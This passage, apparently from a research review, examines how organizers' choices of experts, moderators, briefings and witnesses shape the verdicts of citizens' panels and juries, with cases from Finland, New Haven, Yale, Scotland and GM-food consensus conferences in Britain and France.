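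Leino and colleagues conclude that interactive hearings are not especially prone to domination by experts, and suggest that writing their own questions protected participants. That may be right, but no group received a lecture or a booklet for comparison. Familiarity with the subject is another possible reason. The participants had lived with the pandemic for a year and scored about 32 out of 40 on a knowledge test before the panel began. Few members of a panel on a new technology would start out knowing as much about it.

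Participants in both groups rated the experts' answers as more useful, convincing and relevant on Sunday than on Saturday, although the two groups heard opposite pairs of experts. The ratings therefore do not show which experts a group had missed.

### Hearing about an unfamiliar issue

An experiment by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues gives some idea of how much familiarity matters. They randomized part of a deliberative poll held around New Haven, Connecticut, in March 2002, and published the study in 2010 as *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*. In a deliberative poll, organizers ask a random sample of people for their opinions, send them balanced briefing materials, bring them together for a weekend of moderated discussion and questions to experts, and then ask for their opinions again.

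The researchers analysed 132 participants, who discussed whether the regional airport should expand its passenger service and whether towns should share the property taxes paid by new businesses. They assigned people at random to sixteen small groups. Eight groups discussed the airport first and eight discussed the taxes first, and on Saturday afternoon they swapped topics. Participants answered the same questions by telephone before the weekend, on paper after the first session, and again on Sunday.

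Farrar and colleagues measured views on taxes with an index from −1 to 1, where a higher score means a stronger preference for voluntary or state-encouraged revenue sharing over leaving each town in control of its own revenue. Over the first session, the index rose by 0.313 among those who discussed taxes and fell by 0.012 among those who discussed the airport. After the groups swapped topics, the second group caught up with a rise of 0.318, and by Sunday the two groups stood at 0.250 and 0.232.

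The result for the airport was weaker. Support for expanding the service over ending it fell by 0.168 among those who discussed it first and by 0.085 among the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers think this is because people already knew the airport debate. In the year before the poll, the main local newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport's expansion and mentioned revenue sharing seven times. A new technology is usually more like revenue sharing in this respect, so a first hearing might move a technology panel more than it moved the Finns.

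The experiment also suggests that a booklet has little effect until people discuss its subject. The group that began with the airport had received the same materials on revenue sharing as the other group, but its opinions on taxes did not change until it discussed them. Before that discussion, its share of correct answers on revenue sharing rose only from 27 to 34 percent, while the group that had already discussed the subject went from 24 to 64 percent. The booklet still matters, because the moderators tried to make sure that every argument in it came up, so an argument it left out was less likely to be discussed.

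The organizers balanced the evidence in the same way for both halves, so the experiment cannot show what a different selection of evidence would have done. It also cannot separate the influence of the experts from that of the small-group discussion, as Farrar and colleagues acknowledge. It does show that people change their minds about an obscure issue after hearing about it, and that an early difference between the halves can disappear after a second session, once both have heard the same things.

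### Moderators who take sides

Organizers also choose the moderators. Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, tested what happens when moderators express a view. In 2007, 107 students in an introductory politics course at Yale University voted on their own coursework. They first chose between three short papers and one short paper followed by a long one, then between a single final exam on the whole course and two exams that each covered part of it. The results were binding, and the students did not know they were in an experiment.

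The researchers randomly assigned students to 24 groups of about four or five, each led by a graduate student. The groups discussed each decision for fifteen minutes, then voted in secret. In some groups the moderator stayed neutral. In others the moderator read out three short arguments for one option, at the start, middle and end, and nodded or shook their head as students spoke. The arguments were ordinary. For example, a moderator who favoured the long paper said that coming up with ideas is the hardest part of writing, and that the short paper could serve as a draft of the long one.

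Among students with neutral moderators, 17 percent voted for the long paper, compared with about 37 percent where the moderator argued for it and about 3 percent where the moderator argued against it. In the vote on exams, 94 percent of students with neutral moderators chose two separate exams, compared with about 74 percent where the moderator argued for a single final. Arguing for two exams made little difference, since hardly anyone was left to persuade. The researchers had balanced the assignments so that the moderators would not change the decision of the class as a whole.

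In the first discussion, some randomly chosen groups had a rule that nobody could speak a second time until everyone had had a chance to speak. The rule raised the vote for the less popular paper option by about 17 points, almost as much as a moderator who argued for it. Spada and Vreeland think the rule protected the minority. It had no significant effect on the exam vote, where the minority was much smaller, so one result is not enough to establish the effect. If it holds, an organizer can shift a vote without saying anything about the subject.

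These results are less certain than the published significance levels suggest. Spada and Vreeland treat the students as independent and argue that this needs no adjustment because they formed the groups at random. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, but the members of a group then hear the same moderator and influence one another. If a fifth of the variation lay between groups, the estimate for the long paper would fall from 2.5 standard errors to about 1.9, just short of significance. Still, all four moderator effects were in the predicted direction, and they came from a restrained script that some moderators said they felt paralysed by.

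The experiment cannot separate the effect of the moderator's endorsement from that of the arguments, because the two always came together. It also used students, who may defer to a graduate student more than an adult panel would defer to a facilitator. But the students understood their coursework well and cared about it, while panelists judging an unfamiliar technology would have less basis for resisting a moderator's opinion.

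If a panel had 14 independent voters from an evenly divided population, a moderator who moved votes by 20 points would raise the chance of a favourable majority from about 40 to about 91 percent. The effect might be smaller in a real panel than in the experiment, but even a much smaller effect could decide a close vote.

Spada and Vreeland describe some evidence from outside the classroom, a 2006 study by Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu of a national consultation on economic priorities in São Tomé and Príncipe. Moderators, mostly civil society leaders and officials, led discussions across the country, and the organizers assigned some of them at random to more than one group. Differences between moderators accounted for more than a third of the variation in the groups' conclusions, and groups tended to end up closer to their moderator's view. The researchers recorded the moderators' preferences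 only a week afterwards, so the groups could have influenced the moderators. Spada and Vreeland find this unlikely, because the moderators would have to be both very influential and very easily influenced.

Moderators have less influence when they don't share their own views. According to Spada and Vreeland, a 2009 study by Farrar's team compared active and passive moderating and found no robust difference in participants' policy views. They also cite a 2012 laboratory experiment by Park, in which moderators who appeared more expert were more persuasive. That finding is relevant to panels where a scientist or official from the sponsoring body leads the discussion.

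### Six panels with the same briefing

Unlike these experiments, the 2008 National Citizens' Technology Forum asked panels to write verdicts on a technology. Its subject was human enhancement, the use of nanotechnology and related fields to give people abilities beyond normal health. The panels met at six sites, in Arizona, California, Colorado, Georgia, New Hampshire and Wisconsin. Hamlett, Cobb and Guston (2008) wrote the official report, *National Citizens' Technology Forum*. According to the Foresight Institute's *US citizens weigh in on nanotechnology for human enhancement*, 86 people took part. They studied background material, met face to face, and questioned scientists in nine two-hour online sessions. The panel at each site then wrote its own report.

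Every panel had the same briefing, so differences between their reports show how much panels vary for other reasons, such as their members, their facilitators and the course of their discussions. According to Participedia, all six panels were concerned about regulation and supported programmes to keep the public informed, including further deliberation. Five of the six also raised safety and access to the technologies, and wanted treatment of disease funded ahead of enhancement.

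The shared briefing may have produced this agreement, or most Americans might have raised the same concerns about enhancement anyway. The forum's results can't separate these explanations because no site received a different briefing. All six sites also heard from the same online experts, so even a strong shared influence could have come from the experts rather than the briefing.

One of the six sites did not raise the issue of access to the technologies, although all six had the same booklet. Panels can evidently differ this much with the same briefing, but six sites are too few to say how often this would happen.

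The forum changed opinions. According to Participedia, 55 percent of participants said beforehand that they had no opinion on the technologies, and 3 percent said so afterwards. The share who were at least somewhat certain that the benefits outweighed the risks fell from 82 to 66 percent, according to NC State's *Study Shows Increased Education on Nanotech, Human Enhancement Increases Public Concerns*.

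The 55 percent and 82 percent figures must come from different questions or different subsets of participants. A majority still leaned towards benefits at the end. No comparison group read a different briefing or went without one, so the fall in confidence may have come from the briefing, the experts, the discussions or all three.

### Experiments that vary the evidence on a new technology

No published experiment appears to have given randomly chosen panels different witnesses or different briefing materials on a new technology. Newer studies vary other parts of the process. According to *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, Sandefur, Birdsall, Fishkin and Moyo (2022) experimentally separated parts of the deliberative polling procedure, as Farrar and colleagues had done. Researchers working with the Finnish city of Turku tested how the presence of politicians affects discussion by recruiting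 171 residents to discuss transport planning online in 21 small groups.

Part of the reason may be that organizers want to give every participant the best information they can. Farrar and colleagues point out that if some participants had a substantively different experience, only the rest would get the best version, and fewer people's opinions could inform the public. Their own design avoids this because everyone eventually discusses both issues. The Finnish design does the same with experts. But both designs remove the difference in evidence before the end, when a panel would write its verdict.

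An experiment that gave panels different booklets would have to count panels rather than people, because a panel produces one verdict. Suppose the 2008 forum had given three sites one booklet and three sites another, and all three sites with the first booklet had reached more favourable verdicts than the other three. There are 20 ways to choose which three sites get the first booklet, and two of them would put one booklet's sites entirely above the other's. Even if the booklets made no difference, a complete separation would therefore happen by chance one time in ten, which is above the usual threshold of one in twenty.

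Eight panels can be split into four for each booklet in 70 ways, so if the booklets made no difference, the two sets of verdicts would separate perfectly only about 3 percent of the time. Detecting a smaller effect, which left some overlap, would take more panels. Eight panels of 14 would need 112 people, fewer than took part in the New Haven weekend.

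## When jurors change their minds and whose arguments they use

Nobody appears to have run an experiment that varied the witnesses for panels on a new technology, so much of the evidence comes from researchers who followed ordinary panels. Some surveyed the same jurors several times to find out when their opinions changed. Others read transcripts to see which arguments jurors used after the witnesses had left.

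### The Bloomfield Track jury

The best-known survey study, Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer's *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), followed a 12-person jury in Far North Queensland, Australia, as it considered the future of the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through coastal rainforest. The jurors answered a survey at the start, another between the information phase and formal deliberation, and a third at the end.

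*The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation* (Thompson, Escobar and colleagues, 2021) reports that the jurors' views on the policy options changed a great deal, mostly before formal deliberation began. The jurors also felt that the information phase had influenced them most.

The information phase produced more change than the deliberation. It also came first and lasted three times as long, but Goodin and Niemeyer reject that explanation because the changes were not proportional to the time spent and did not all run in one direction. They credit both the information and the arguing that jurors do in their own heads while they listen, partly because they know they will soon have to defend an opinion in front of the others.

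Their reply is inconclusive because people's first answers on an unfamiliar subject tend to be unstable, as the Dutch research on carbon storage suggested. Opinions could therefore move most between the first two surveys whatever happened in between. Stronger evidence on timing comes from citizens' assemblies in Canada, whose members discussed the subject, received information and then discussed it again. Thompson and colleagues report that the information had the most influence there too.

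An Irish panel in 2011 had different results. The researchers sent a control group the same information packs but did not bring its members together to deliberate, and the group's opinions changed less than the panelists' did. In New Haven, similarly, the briefing materials hardly changed opinions on tax sharing until people discussed the issue. But reading a pack at home is a weak substitute for questioning a witness, so neither result shows that witnesses have little influence.

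### Three juries on wind farms

Between October 2013 and February 2014, a research team held citizens' juries on onshore wind farms in three Scottish towns, with 47 jurors. The team chose the towns for their different experience of wind farms. Coldstream (15 jurors) had none nearby and none planned, Helensburgh (14) had a proposal in its early stages, and Aberfeldy (18) had a large one operating within 10 kilometres. A market research company recruited the jurors in person for "public conversations about environmental issues". It kept the real subject secret to avoid filling the juries with people who already cared about wind farms.

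Each jury met on two Saturdays, two or three weeks apart, and had to propose principles for decisions about wind farm development. On the first Saturday an academic introduced energy and climate change. A supporter and an opponent of wind power then spoke, followed by a different supporter and opponent on wind farms in particular. After each session the jurors wrote questions in small groups and put them to the witnesses. They took home a handbook, and a week before the second Saturday they received written replies to questions the witnesses had not had time to answer. On the second Saturday they deliberated without witnesses and ranked their principles.

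The jurors answered the same questions at the start and end of each day. Thompson and colleagues scored each answer from −2 to +2 and combined the answers into three scales, with higher scores meaning a more favourable view of wind power. The energy policy scale has six statements and runs from −12 to 12. The scales for wind farms in the juror's own area and for wind farm planning have seven statements each and run from −14 to 14.

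| | Average at start | Change in information phase | Change between the two Saturdays | Change in deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Energy policy** | | | | |
| All jurors | 2.64 | −3.11 | −0.02 | −0.81 |
| Coldstream | 2.73 | −1.93 | +1.07 | −1.00 |
| Helensburgh | 0.43 | −7.00 | +0.21 | −1.85 |
| Aberfeldy | 4.28 | −1.06 | −1.11 | +0.17 |
| **Wind farms in own area** | | | | |
| All jurors | 0.17 | −2.36 | +0.19 | −0.53 |
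| Coldstream | 0.07 | −0.40 | +0.53 | −0.87 |
| Helensburgh | −1.29 | −5.64 | 0.00 | +1.00 |
| Aberfeldy | 1.39 | −1.45 | +0.06 | −1.44 |
| **Wind farm planning** | | | | |
| All jurors | 3.85 | −2.23 | −0.22 | −0.49 |
| Coldstream | 4.40 | −1.67 | +1.07 | −0.93 |
| Helensburgh | 1.36 | −4.86 | −1.86 | −0.35 |
| Aberfeldy | 5.33 | −0.66 | 0.00 | −0.23 |

On average, the 47 jurors moved most during the information phase on all three scales, and they moved against wind power. In the weeks between the two Saturdays, 88 percent of jurors looked for more information from the handbook, the witnesses' answers, friends and family, or the internet, but the averages hardly changed.

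Thompson and colleagues conclude, as Goodin and Niemeyer had, that the information phase influences jurors' opinions most. Their evidence depends heavily on one town, Helensburgh, where the energy policy score fell by 7 points over six statements, an average of more than one step per statement for each juror. Helensburgh's 14 jurors account for about two thirds of the overall fall in the information phase on energy policy and planning, and slightly more on local wind farms.

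The 33 jurors outside Helensburgh moved by 1.46 points on energy policy in the information phase and 0.36 points in deliberation. On wind farms in their own area, they moved slightly more in deliberation (1.18 points) than in the information phase (0.97). When Thompson and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for similarities between jurors in the same town, none of the falls in the information phase was significant at the 5 percent level. Three towns are too few for such a model to be reliable, but the result is still a reason not to treat the 47 jurors as independent of one another.

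An earlier report on the same juries, *Involving communities in deliberation* (Roberts and Escobar, 2015), was more cautious. It found that in Coldstream and Aberfeldy the information phase was no different from the others. Individual jurors revised their views throughout, but in both directions, so the averages moved little and are a poor measure of how many people changed their minds.

The result also depends on the question. After hearing the witnesses, jurors in Coldstream and Aberfeldy became slightly more favourable when asked whether wind energy had been good or bad for Scotland overall, but their scores on energy policy fell. Most also said they felt more supportive of wind energy or had not changed their opinion. People can believe that wind farms have done some good and doubt that Scotland should build more without contradicting themselves. But a researcher who had asked only one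 of these questions would have reached opposite conclusions about the witnesses' influence depending on which one they chose.

### The same witnesses in Helensburgh and Aberfeldy

Jurors in Helensburgh and Aberfeldy heard the same five witnesses in the same format, yet support on energy policy fell by 7 points in one town and 1 point in the other, so the choice of witnesses alone cannot explain the difference.

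Roberts and Escobar think the most likely explanation is the make-up of the Helensburgh jury. It had few supporters of wind power from the start, and the recruitment company found that most of those who failed to turn up were moderate supporters. The one juror who favoured wind farms reported feeling like "the only one". Roberts and Escobar cite group polarization, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme when they talk to one another. Several jurors wrote afterwards that the group's agreement had reinforced their opinion.

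The timing makes this explanation less convincing. Most of Helensburgh's fall came on the first Saturday, before formal deliberation began, and its score for local wind farms recovered by a point during deliberation. Like-minded talk could still have caused the fall, but only while jurors were writing questions in small groups or chatting over coffee. Thompson and colleagues warn that the information phase includes a good deal of discussion, so a change of opinion during it is not purely an effect of the witnesses.

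Helensburgh also differed in being close to a nuclear submarine base, where some jurors worked. Several jurors repeatedly suggested nuclear power instead of wind, and one witness took the same position. Nuclear was not among the jurors' top five energy sources at the start, but they ranked it second by the end of the first Saturday. Aberfeldy jurors' preferences among the other energy sources did not change. The witness's argument seems to have persuaded jurors who were already receptive to it, much as the same paragraphs on nanotechnology moved individualists and communitarians in different directions. The planned wind farm may also have mattered, but many Helensburgh jurors had not known about it.

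A balanced list of witnesses therefore does not guarantee a balanced hearing. The jurors who stayed away could have questioned the opponents' claims on the first Saturday and defended the supporters' arguments on the second.

### How the organizers found their witnesses

The Scottish project's oversight panel, which included supporters and opponents of wind farms, drew up the list of possible witnesses. Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues (2020), in *Experts and evidence in deliberation*, rank five ways of choosing witnesses by how much say the jurors have, and this one is second lowest. In practice, though, the choice of witnesses depended largely on who was free. The organizers approached 25 people to secure seven witnesses, and two thirds of those approached declined because of other commitments. The organizers could find nobody else for one of the seven places, so they used a member of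 the oversight panel.

The organizers wanted the same five people at every jury, but few could attend three Saturdays in different parts of the country. Coldstream therefore heard a different opponent of wind power in the second session and a different supporter in the third. Thompson and colleagues judge that the substitutions made little difference to how opinions changed across the juries.

The jurors' own comments leave some room for doubt. When the researchers asked what had influenced them most on the first Saturday, most of the full comments from Coldstream were about benefits to the community, including community ownership of wind farms. The supporter in the third session made this kind of argument, and Coldstream had a different supporter from the other two towns. Several Helensburgh jurors instead named the second session, which one called an "eye-opener" to the disadvantages of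 wind farms. Coldstream's supporter may have explained community ownership better, or the jurors there may have been readier to like the idea. With one jury for each combination of witnesses, it is impossible to tell which.

All three juries heard only male witnesses, because none of the several women the organizers invited could attend. They also heard no witnesses who lived near wind farms, because the oversight panel chose not to include them, although at least half of the witnesses later said that such testimony would have strengthened the sessions. The witnesses received expenses but no fee. Roberts and colleagues suggest that such unpaid work appeals most to people with strong views, which would also explain why neutral witnesses are hard to find.

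The experts who were available also had considerable freedom. The organizers asked the academic who opened the proceedings to explain the context "rather as a teacher might", and the others to present evidence, stories and arguments. They asked all the speakers to send their slides in advance, but none did, so nobody checked the slides before the jurors saw them. Most speakers reused their slides unchanged from one jury to the next, which makes the towns easier to compare because the juries saw much the same presentations.

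Roberts and colleagues interviewed all seven witnesses about six months later and five again after the project published its results. At least three thought their job was to educate the jurors, and four doubted that jurors could learn much in the time available. The jurors' scores on factual questions about energy and climate change did rise, mostly on the first Saturday. Each witness considered their own evidence sound and other witnesses' evidence unreliable. Three suggested the organizers should have screened the evidence beforehand. Roberts and colleagues agree that some witnesses made unsupported claims.

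Jurors and other witnesses were particularly concerned that the opening speaker might not be neutral. One complaint was that nobody was there to cross-examine him. Every other witness spoke alongside an opponent. His talk introduced the whole subject, and if Druckman and Bolsen are right about how first opinions form, jurors would have been easiest to influence at that point.

### Which evidence the jurors used

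The project transcribed only the second Saturday, when the jurors had to make their case to one another. They treated evidence on health and the environment quite differently from evidence on money.

On health and the environment, jurors mostly wanted someone trustworthy to tell them the facts. In all three towns they asked for clear or unbiased information, but they rarely discussed what would make it unbiased, beyond asking who had paid for it. One group in Aberfeldy tried to settle whether wind farms harm the health of people nearby, but could only call the claim "not proven", a verdict then available in Scottish criminal trials alongside "guilty" and "not guilty".

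The jurors argued with the experts about costs and benefits. A group in Helensburgh wanted electricity bills to show how much wind power had cost or saved each household. In Aberfeldy, jurors pointed out that wind farms might drive tourists away, and debated whether a financial gain could justify building one against the wishes of most local people. Other jurors doubted the statistics altogether and suggested that accountants could make them show anything.

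One reason may be that everyone pays electricity bills but few people have studied the effects of turbine noise. The evidence was also lopsided. Opponents of wind power described harm to health and wildlife in both of their sessions, while supporters spoke about climate change and offered no evidence on these local effects. The handbook included some material on noise and health but nothing on effects on the local environment. Jurors had no second expert to check the opponents' claims against, and they asked the witnesses fewer questions about these subjects than about money and planning.

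The gap in the evidence plausibly led to the gap in the discussion, but comparing the three juries can't confirm this because they all lacked the same evidence. A jury that heard an acoustics specialist and a doctor might have argued about health as vigorously as these three argued about bills, or it might have deferred to the experts.

Some arguments from the first day reappear in the verdicts. The juries' principles supported stronger benefits for communities, more gain for the local economy and even public ownership, as a corrective to private profits. Opponents had complained that landowners and energy companies profited at the expense of local people, and supporters had described wind farms partly owned by communities. The jurors seem to have accepted the opponents' complaint and adopted the supporters' solution. But this resemblance is weak evidence that the witnesses influenced them,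 because anyone who has lived near a large Scottish estate could have had the same complaint before hearing a witness.

The organizers also stayed involved on the second day. Two of them acted as information officers, who answered questions from the handbook and the witnesses' presentations, corrected misunderstandings and challenged jurors who agreed too easily. When a group in Coldstream questioned some statistics, an officer reassured the group that all the figures from the information sessions had sources. However, the witnesses' brief had not explicitly asked for references, and few witnesses had supplied links to other material. Roberts and Escobar found the officers useful for deepening the jurors' understanding, and the officers seem to have meant well. But their role let the people who had arranged the evidence vouch for it while the jurors were deciding what to believe.

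Researchers have also looked for such influence in a British Columbia panel on biobanks, which store human tissue samples and health data for research. MacLean and Burgess (2010) examined the influence of experts and stakeholders on the panelists, and Walmsley (2010) examined how the event framed biobanks. Transcripts suit this work because they record which words panelists used and when.

### From movement to dependence

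When jurors change their opinions during the information phase, this suggests that the choice of witnesses could matter. But the size of the change does not show how much it depended on who spoke, a limitation shared by any questionnaire given before and after a panel.

Suppose a jury falls 5 points, from +2 to −3. If any competent list of witnesses would have had the same effect, because jurors become more cautious once they see how complicated the subject is, then the choice of witnesses made no difference. Thompson and colleagues suspect that something like this happened in Scotland, where hearing about the complexity of the issue made many jurors more sceptical.

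If a jury begins at +2, and an opponent lowers its average by 3 points and a supporter raises it by 3, it finishes where it started and the surveys show no change. Without the supporter, it would have finished at −1. This resembles what some Aberfeldy jurors described. One felt less supportive of wind farms after the second session, then supported them "a little" after the third. Aberfeldy's averages were fairly stable on the first Saturday, but its jurors might have reached a different view without the witness who brought some of them back to supporting wind farms.

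The size of a shift in jurors' views, even one as large as Helensburgh's, therefore doesn't prove how much the witness list mattered. Researchers compare panels, but they often vary something other than the witnesses. Setälä, Grönlund and Herne (2010), for instance, had Finnish groups discuss a new nuclear power station and compared groups that ended with a vote to groups that wrote a joint statement. The later Finnish experiment on COVID-19 restrictions is a rare exception because it varied the experts.

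The Scottish results show how a comparison of two witness lists could go wrong. Helensburgh finished about 9 points below Coldstream on energy policy and more than 10 below Aberfeldy. If the organizers had given one town a new list of witnesses, differences of that size between towns could easily have hidden the list's effect or been mistaken for it. It would be safer to hold two juries in each town, one with each list, and compare the two. With three towns, there would be a one in four chance that the same list produced the more favourable jury in every town, even if the lists had no effect. With six towns, that chance would fall to about 3 percent.

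## Consensus conferences on genetically modified food

Organizers of consensus conferences in the 1990s chose genetically modified (GM) crops and food more often than any other technology, so this topic has the most verdicts from panels with different organizers. Scientists alter the genes of a GM crop directly, for example so that it kills insects or survives a weedkiller. In *Between Consensus and Citizens*, Marris and Joly (1999) list 19 conferences held outside Denmark by the end of 1999. They count 12 on genetic technologies, including ten on GM organisms in food and farming.

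The panels differed in organizer, witnesses, country and year, so no single comparison can isolate the effect of an organizer's choices. Most also met late in the technology's development. The Danish Board of Technology held its first panel, on gene technology, in 1987, when much about the technology was still undecided. By 1996 farmers were growing GM crops on a large scale and selling them on the world market. Marris and Joly argue that governments turned to consensus conferences at this stage mainly to escape a controversy that their usual procedures had failed to settle.

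### Britain, 1994

The first British conference came before that controversy. Staff at the Science Museum in London proposed it, and the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council, which funds biology research with public money, paid for it. The council hesitated until the organizers chose GM crops, which seemed the least contentious area of biotechnology. According to the Open University's *Consensus conference on plant biotechnology*, the timing reflected an interest in the format rather than a pressing need to influence policy.

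The organizers advertised for panel members in regional newspapers, and their steering committee chose sixteen from more than 400 applicants. Times Higher Education reported at the time that the panel put seven questions to its experts, including how plant biotechnology would affect consumers, what moral problems it raised and whether regulation could be effective.

The organizers prepared a list of experts, and the panel nominated its witnesses. Two members of the steering committee tried to keep representatives of "extreme" anti-biotechnology groups off the list but failed.

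In its report, the panel listed benefits and risks and said that society would have to adapt its economic and social structures to get the best from the technology. The panel asked for compulsory labelling of GM food and opposed any extension of patent rights, which put it at odds with government policy. It called British regulation among the most stringent but said it could be improved.

The Science Museum described the panel's verdict as "qualified support". The Genetics Forum, a campaign group, published extracts from the report under the title "Whose consensus?" to show how far the panel disagreed with the government. The report contained passages that supported both readings. Officials at the environment ministry used it to defend their regulations against companies and other ministries that wanted to loosen them.

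Derrick Purdue, an early critic, argued that the organizers had divided the participants into people who ask and people who answer. Panel members had to exaggerate their ignorance to play their part, and they deferred to experts even on matters outside the experts' competence. In the public sessions, Purdue wrote, the chairman tended to let supporters of biotechnology speak with authority on almost anything, while campaigners had to prove their expertise. He also reported that the organizers told the panel to write a single report with no minority views.

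In the best-known account from the organizers' side, Simon Joss and John Durant record that panel members talked among themselves about who was "in control" of the technology, including who set research priorities and who was accountable. By the final report, these concerns had narrowed mostly to safety controls and patents.

Other parts of the insiders' account support the organizers. Campaign groups publicly accused them of belonging to the pro-GM lobby and said the panel would not be able to form its own opinion. The panel responded by expelling everyone connected with the steering committee, including its own facilitator, while it wrote the report. So the organizers could not have steered the drafting in person, although their list of experts and rule about a single report still applied.

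The Open University thinks the report was rather bland because all sixteen members had to agree. That requirement may also explain the narrowing more simply than deference does. If so, the requirement did more to shape the verdict than the choice of witnesses did.

### France, 1998

The French conference is the best-documented case of an organizer controlling most of what a panel learned. France had been the EU country most favourable to GM crops. In June 1996 it alone voted to approve Bt176, a maize that resists insects and a herbicide. In February 1997, after the European Commission had approved the maize, the French government unexpectedly allowed its sale but banned its cultivation. A new left-green government lifted the ban that November and, in the same announcement, promised a public debate on the Danish model. Eight campaign groups called this a fait accompli because the government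 would consult the public only after approving the crop.

The government handed the conference to OPECST, a parliamentary office that assesses scientific and technological choices. Its members come from both houses of parliament, with left and right equally represented. The office insisted that ministers have no say in who sat on the steering committee or who taught the panel. It put the conference under Jean-Yves Le Déaut, a Socialist member of parliament who was already running an inquiry into GM crops. He had about six months, half the time the Danish Board considers necessary.

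Marris and Joly describe three departures from the Danish rules, all of which increased the organizers' control. The steering committee consisted of the four scientists already advising Le Déaut and three social scientists, with no interested parties. It held no hearing at which interested parties could comment on the plans. It also recruited the panel through a marketing agency, because one member feared that newspaper advertisements would attract "submarines" sent by pressure groups.

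Le Déaut's inquiry also shaped what the panel heard. University professors and public-sector researchers taught the preparatory weekends. The committee drew up a list of themes from Le Déaut's private hearings with experts and sent it to these teachers, asking them to cover the themes "even if they seem to you unimportant or complex". The panel then had to choose its witnesses from people Le Déaut had already heard. A subject missing from his inquiry could reach the panel only if a teacher, a witness or a panel member raised it.

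Several environmental groups refused to take part. They objected that fifteen people could not represent France, that most of the organizers and teachers were sympathetic to biotechnology, and that no briefing could be neutral. They wanted the panel to hear conflicting information from rival groups instead. They also feared that the panel would invite only the large organizations it had heard of.

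The committee answered that pressure groups had already captured the public debate. Committee member Philippe Roqueplo wrote that it wanted to set up a small debate that nobody, "especially not" the organizers, could manipulate. The office stressed its independence from the government but did little to let outsiders check how it ran the conference. Le Déaut planned to keep the names of the committee members and teachers secret, but gave way under pressure from the environmental groups. The office filmed the sessions but released the tapes only after the conference, and it refused to commission an official evaluation.

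Panel members interrupted their teachers and the experts and made them return to points they had skipped, so the panel did not behave as either side had feared. The newspaper *Libération* ran a headline about citizens being discourteous to specialists. The panel questioned 27 experts, including representatives of Novartis, which owned the Bt176 maize, and Monsanto. It also heard calls for a moratorium from some scientists, the Green party, campaign groups and a radical farmers' union.

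Many observers summed up the verdict as a "yes, but". The table compares the panel's main demands with the government's policy before and after the conference.

| Subject | Government, November 1997 | Panel, June 1998 | Government, July 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing and selling GM crops | Bt176 maize allowed; no approvals for other plants until the debate ended | No opposition in principle; part of the panel wanted a moratorium until its conditions were met | Two more kinds of maize allowed; two-year moratorium on crops such as oilseed rape that can cross with other species |
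| Labelling | Promise of precise labelling | Clear labelling, with GM and non-GM products kept apart throughout the food chain | Labelling, with a national system for tracing GM plants |
| Expert committee that assesses GM crops | More open to consumer and environmental groups | Representatives of society, in a subcommittee of their own | Reform to make it more transparent |
| Antibiotic resistance genes | No announcement | Ban | Case-by-case decisions |

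Developers insert antibiotic resistance genes to identify the plant cells they have successfully modified, and critics worry that bacteria could acquire these genes. The panel did not get everything it asked for on this issue. It also asked for new laws on liability for future harm and more public money for research. Le Déaut's report endorsed most of the panel's recommendations, but he wanted any citizens' committee to be separate from the experts.

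The panel's demands were close to the policy that the government had announced seven months earlier, and officials told Marris and Joly that the panel had supported them. Marris and Joly think the government had already moved towards what citizens wanted, and that the conference confirmed this and helped the new policy's supporters inside government. The organizers could also have steered the panel towards the verdict the government needed. The panel's disagreement with the government over antibiotic resistance genes is evidence against this, although a steered panel might still have disagreed on one point.

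Some details of the panel's report do suggest that its contents depended on who had spoken. The panel asked for public money to guarantee that research was independent of multinational companies. Its teachers were public-sector scientists, and Marris and Joly think that some scientists used the conference to defend public research against closer ties with industry. The panel may have held this view anyway, since many French people regard the state as an impartial servant of the public. The source of the partial call for a moratorium is clearer, because several participants had urged the panel to make one and such demands are unusual in consensus conference reports.

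The French report also makes no recommendation on patents, although the British panel had taken a firm position on them four years earlier. Marris and Joly note that the conference did not focus on patents, and that patents entered the French debate only that summer, after the EU adopted a directive on them. A panel is unlikely to make demands about something that neither its witnesses nor the newspapers have mentioned. This is evidence that the agenda influences what a panel recommends, but it is hard to separate the effect of the organizers' choices from the lack of public debate in France at the time.

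### The assumptions that panels did not question

New Zealand held a consensus conference on plant biotechnology in 1996. In a 2003 article, Joanna Goven, a political scientist at the University of Canterbury, argued that the way the organizers managed bias kept basic assumptions from being questioned. Organizers usually deal with bias by pairing a known supporter with a known opponent, or by excluding people with an obvious interest. Neither method deals with an assumption that most people in the room share, such as the belief that a country must develop biotechnology to compete, because nobody recognizes it as a bias.

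Goven described three ways a panel's doubts lose their force, which she called assimilation, resignation and externalization. In assimilation, members restate a worry in terms that existing institutions can handle. The British panel's concern about who controlled the technology could be an example, since it ended up as proposals on safety and patents. In resignation, members come to see a development as inevitable and stop arguing about it. The French panel came at least close to this when it accepted that France had to catch up with foreign competitors in technology. In externalization, members treat a concern as real but outside what the panel can address. An example would be a panel that objects to the power of large companies but decides that trade policy is someone else's responsibility.

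In *Dialogue, governance, and biotechnology*, Goven (2006) looks beyond New Zealand and argues that the purpose and political setting of a public dialogue matter more than its method. Governments invite the public to discuss biotechnology while insisting that the economy needs it. Yet studies in several countries find that people worry about this economic push, including profit-driven research, weak regulators and the growing power of biotechnology companies. Even if the organizer picks the toxicologists fairly, a discussion of safety rules cannot settle those worries.

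Levidow's *Democratizing Agri-Biotechnology?* (2009) makes a similar argument about Europe. It concludes that official exercises helped hold governments accountable for how they regulated GM crops but not for the decision to pursue them. In Levidow's phrase, the exercises tended to "biotechnologise democracy" instead of democratizing technology.

In the early 1990s the Berlin Science Centre, with money from a ministry that promoted biotechnology, brought together about fifty people to assess crops that survive weedkillers. They were campaigners, regulators, farming representatives and others rather than a lay panel. The organizers asked what consequences these crops would have. Environmental groups wanted to ask how farmers should control weeds, so that they could compare the crops with other methods, but the organizers refused.

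The choice of question affected what counted as a benefit. A crop that lets farmers use a less harmful weedkiller looks like an improvement over ordinary intensive farming. It might look much worse compared with a method that uses no weedkiller, but the exercise did not consider that comparison. The organizers' rules also required critics to prove a risk before the state could restrict the crops, but did not require supporters to prove a benefit.

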